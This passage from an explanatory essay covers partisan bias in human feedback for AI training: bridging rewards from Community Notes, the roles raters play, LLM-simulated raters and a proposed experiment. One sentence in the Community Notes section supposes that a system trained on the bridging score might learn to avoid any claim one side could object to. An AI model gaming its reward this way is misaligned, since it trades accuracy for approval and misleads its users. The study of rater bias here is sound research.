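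It offers no protection against a cue that influences both camps, so if both favor longer answers, length will raise i_n.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using this method to train AI systems to write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and the formula would convert those predictions into i_n, which would serve as the reward. The paper presents this as a research agenda and doesn't report a system trained this way. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested notes written by AI on X itself. Raters on the left, center and right all marked these notes helpful more often, and unhelpful less often, than notes written by people. This is encouraging, but the study evaluated finished notes, not the effects of training with i_n as the reward. A system trained to maximize i_n might learn to avoid any claim that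 one side could object to.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses mathematics similar to that of bridging, but for the opposite purpose. It separates personal tastes from features of the answers so each user can have their own reward model, whereas bridging discards the part that differs between camps.

### When a partisan choice is a legitimate claim

Whether developers should discard that part depends on why they asked raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that raters can stand in for the developer, provide evidence or exercise authority, and that each role calls for different treatment. The roles and tasks below come from the paper, and the last column applies them to partisan choices.

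| Rater's role | Example of a task | What a partisan choice counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the developer | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | An error, unless the developer would choose the same way |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | An error, if loyalty changed the answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Part of the result, if raters represent the community |
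| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stand on a political controversy? | A vote |

If raters have authority, a rating given out of loyalty to one side should count as much as a considered opinion, just as an election counts every valid ballot, including those cast out of party loyalty. A "no preference" option is still useful, because a rater who guesses isn't making any claim.

Under the paper's account, raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Their clicks would also be hard to call votes if they didn't know they were voting. A question such as "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" makes their role clearer than asking which answer is better.

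Common quality checks can remove raters who disagree with a developer's researchers, and the developer then can't claim that the remaining raters have the authority to speak for the public. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it treated agreement with its researchers below 75% as a reason to reject an applicant. This made sense for InstructGPT because OpenAI openly said that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences.

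The paper recommends giving raters authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer, even though the question has a correct answer. A representative panel might reasonably decide whether the chatbot discusses the election, but it can't decide who won. Developers should therefore ask separately whether an answer is accurate and whether the chatbot should give it, in line with the paper's general advice to split judgments into parts and treat each according to the role that fits it.

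### Simulated raters

Using AI systems to imitate raters costs developers much less than hiring people. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested such imitations against 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Each person had made at least 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. They gave open models from three families a person's age, sex and left–right position, and had the models choose between the same pairs.

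In Chile, the models' choices matched the real person's 51% to 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The simulated people were also far too similar. Their positions on a two-dimensional map based on everyone's choices had 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance found among real people in the main comparisons. Swapping the order of two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices.

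The prompts gave political position as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. Telling one model which end was left changed 21% to 28% of its choices but improved its agreement with real people by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In Chile, where the model had been getting the political divide partly backward, the correlation between the real and simulated left–right differences rose from −0.44 to 0.41. But the simulated left and right were then about 2.7 times as far apart in their views of the proposals as the real left and right, while simulated individuals became even more alike.

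The simulated raters behaved like stereotypes of the left and right, as in the study that found AI imitations exaggerating differences on gender roles. Developers who used them to compare the three accounts would overestimate the support for group identity. Richer descriptions of each person might help, since age, sex and a number leave out most of what makes people different. The study also didn't test the leading closed models.

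The researchers fitted several models to the Chileans' first 18 choices, then used the models to predict the last two.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Simulated raters, across prompts and models | 53.0% to 61.4% |
| Spatial map of people and proposals | 66.2% |
| Bradley–Terry score for each proposal | 67.9% |
| Background information and the proposals | 68.7% |

Even for purely political choices, one score per proposal predicted people's choices slightly better than a map with a position for every person. Personal preferences also failed to improve predictions in feedback on AI answers. But people's positions on the map did contain political information, since adding them to background information raised the accuracy of predicting whether someone identified with the left or the right from 51.6% to 67.4%. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's results suggest that 18 choices reveal something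 about a person's politics, but too little to improve predictions of their next choice.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A single experiment could test all three accounts on AI answers by varying content, group labels, repetition and stakes. Researchers would first ask Democrats and Republicans for their positions on about ten issues, including how many immigrants the country should admit each year. They would also ask for reasons on both sides, to identify people with mixed feelings. Two weeks later, the same people would compare pairs of AI answers.

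Each answer would recommend an exact number, so the researchers would know how far it was from the rater's position. For example, if Maria wants 1.4 million immigrants a year, some of her pairs would include an answer that recommends 3 million. The researchers would randomly choose one answer in each pair and randomly label its proposal as having been supported by Democratic or Republican politicians. To keep the labels truthful, they would use proposals with supporters in both parties.

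*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used a similar method for a different purpose. GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from a human expert.

After another two weeks, raters would see the same pairs again, with the label moved to the other answer in half of them. To vary the stakes, the researchers would tell some raters that their choice alone decides which answer a working chatbot gives to the next 100 people who ask. They would tell the others that a majority vote of all raters decides.

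| Change | Closeness | Group loyalty | Preferences formed while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer on the rater's side goes much further than they want | Support falls | Support stays high | Support depends on which arguments come to mind |
| The party label moves to the other answer | Almost no effect, because the numbers are exact | Choices follow the party | Choices follow the party mainly among people with mixed feelings |
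| The rater sees an identical pair two weeks later | Same choice | Same choice | Frequent reversals |
| The rater's choice alone decides | No effect | No effect if loyalty is sincere, weaker label effect if it is expressive | Weaker label effect if raters read more carefully |

The last row gives two possible reasons for a weaker label effect, and reading time would help tell them apart. Raters who were only showing support for their party already know which content they prefer, so they could change their choice without reading longer. Raters who form their preferences on the spot would need to spend more time on the text.

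The main analysis could use the formula

log-odds of choosing A = c × D + h × L + k × L × S.

D is how much closer A is to the rater's position than B is. L is +1 if the label favors A from the rater's point of view and −1 if it favors B. S is 1 if the rater's choice alone decides and 0 otherwise. A large c would be evidence that closeness affects choices, a large h would be evidence that group labels do, and a negative k would mean that the label matters less when the stakes are higher. If people form their preferences while answering, estimates of c and h for the same person should change between sessions.

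The effect of stakes would be the hardest to detect. Suppose moving the label shifts choices by 14 percentage points, and raising the stakes cuts that shift to 7 points. The 14-point shift is about what Haverals and Martin's experiment found when it swapped human and AI labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, researchers would need about 6,400 choices, or 640 people making 10 choices each. They would need more if each person's choices tend to be similar.
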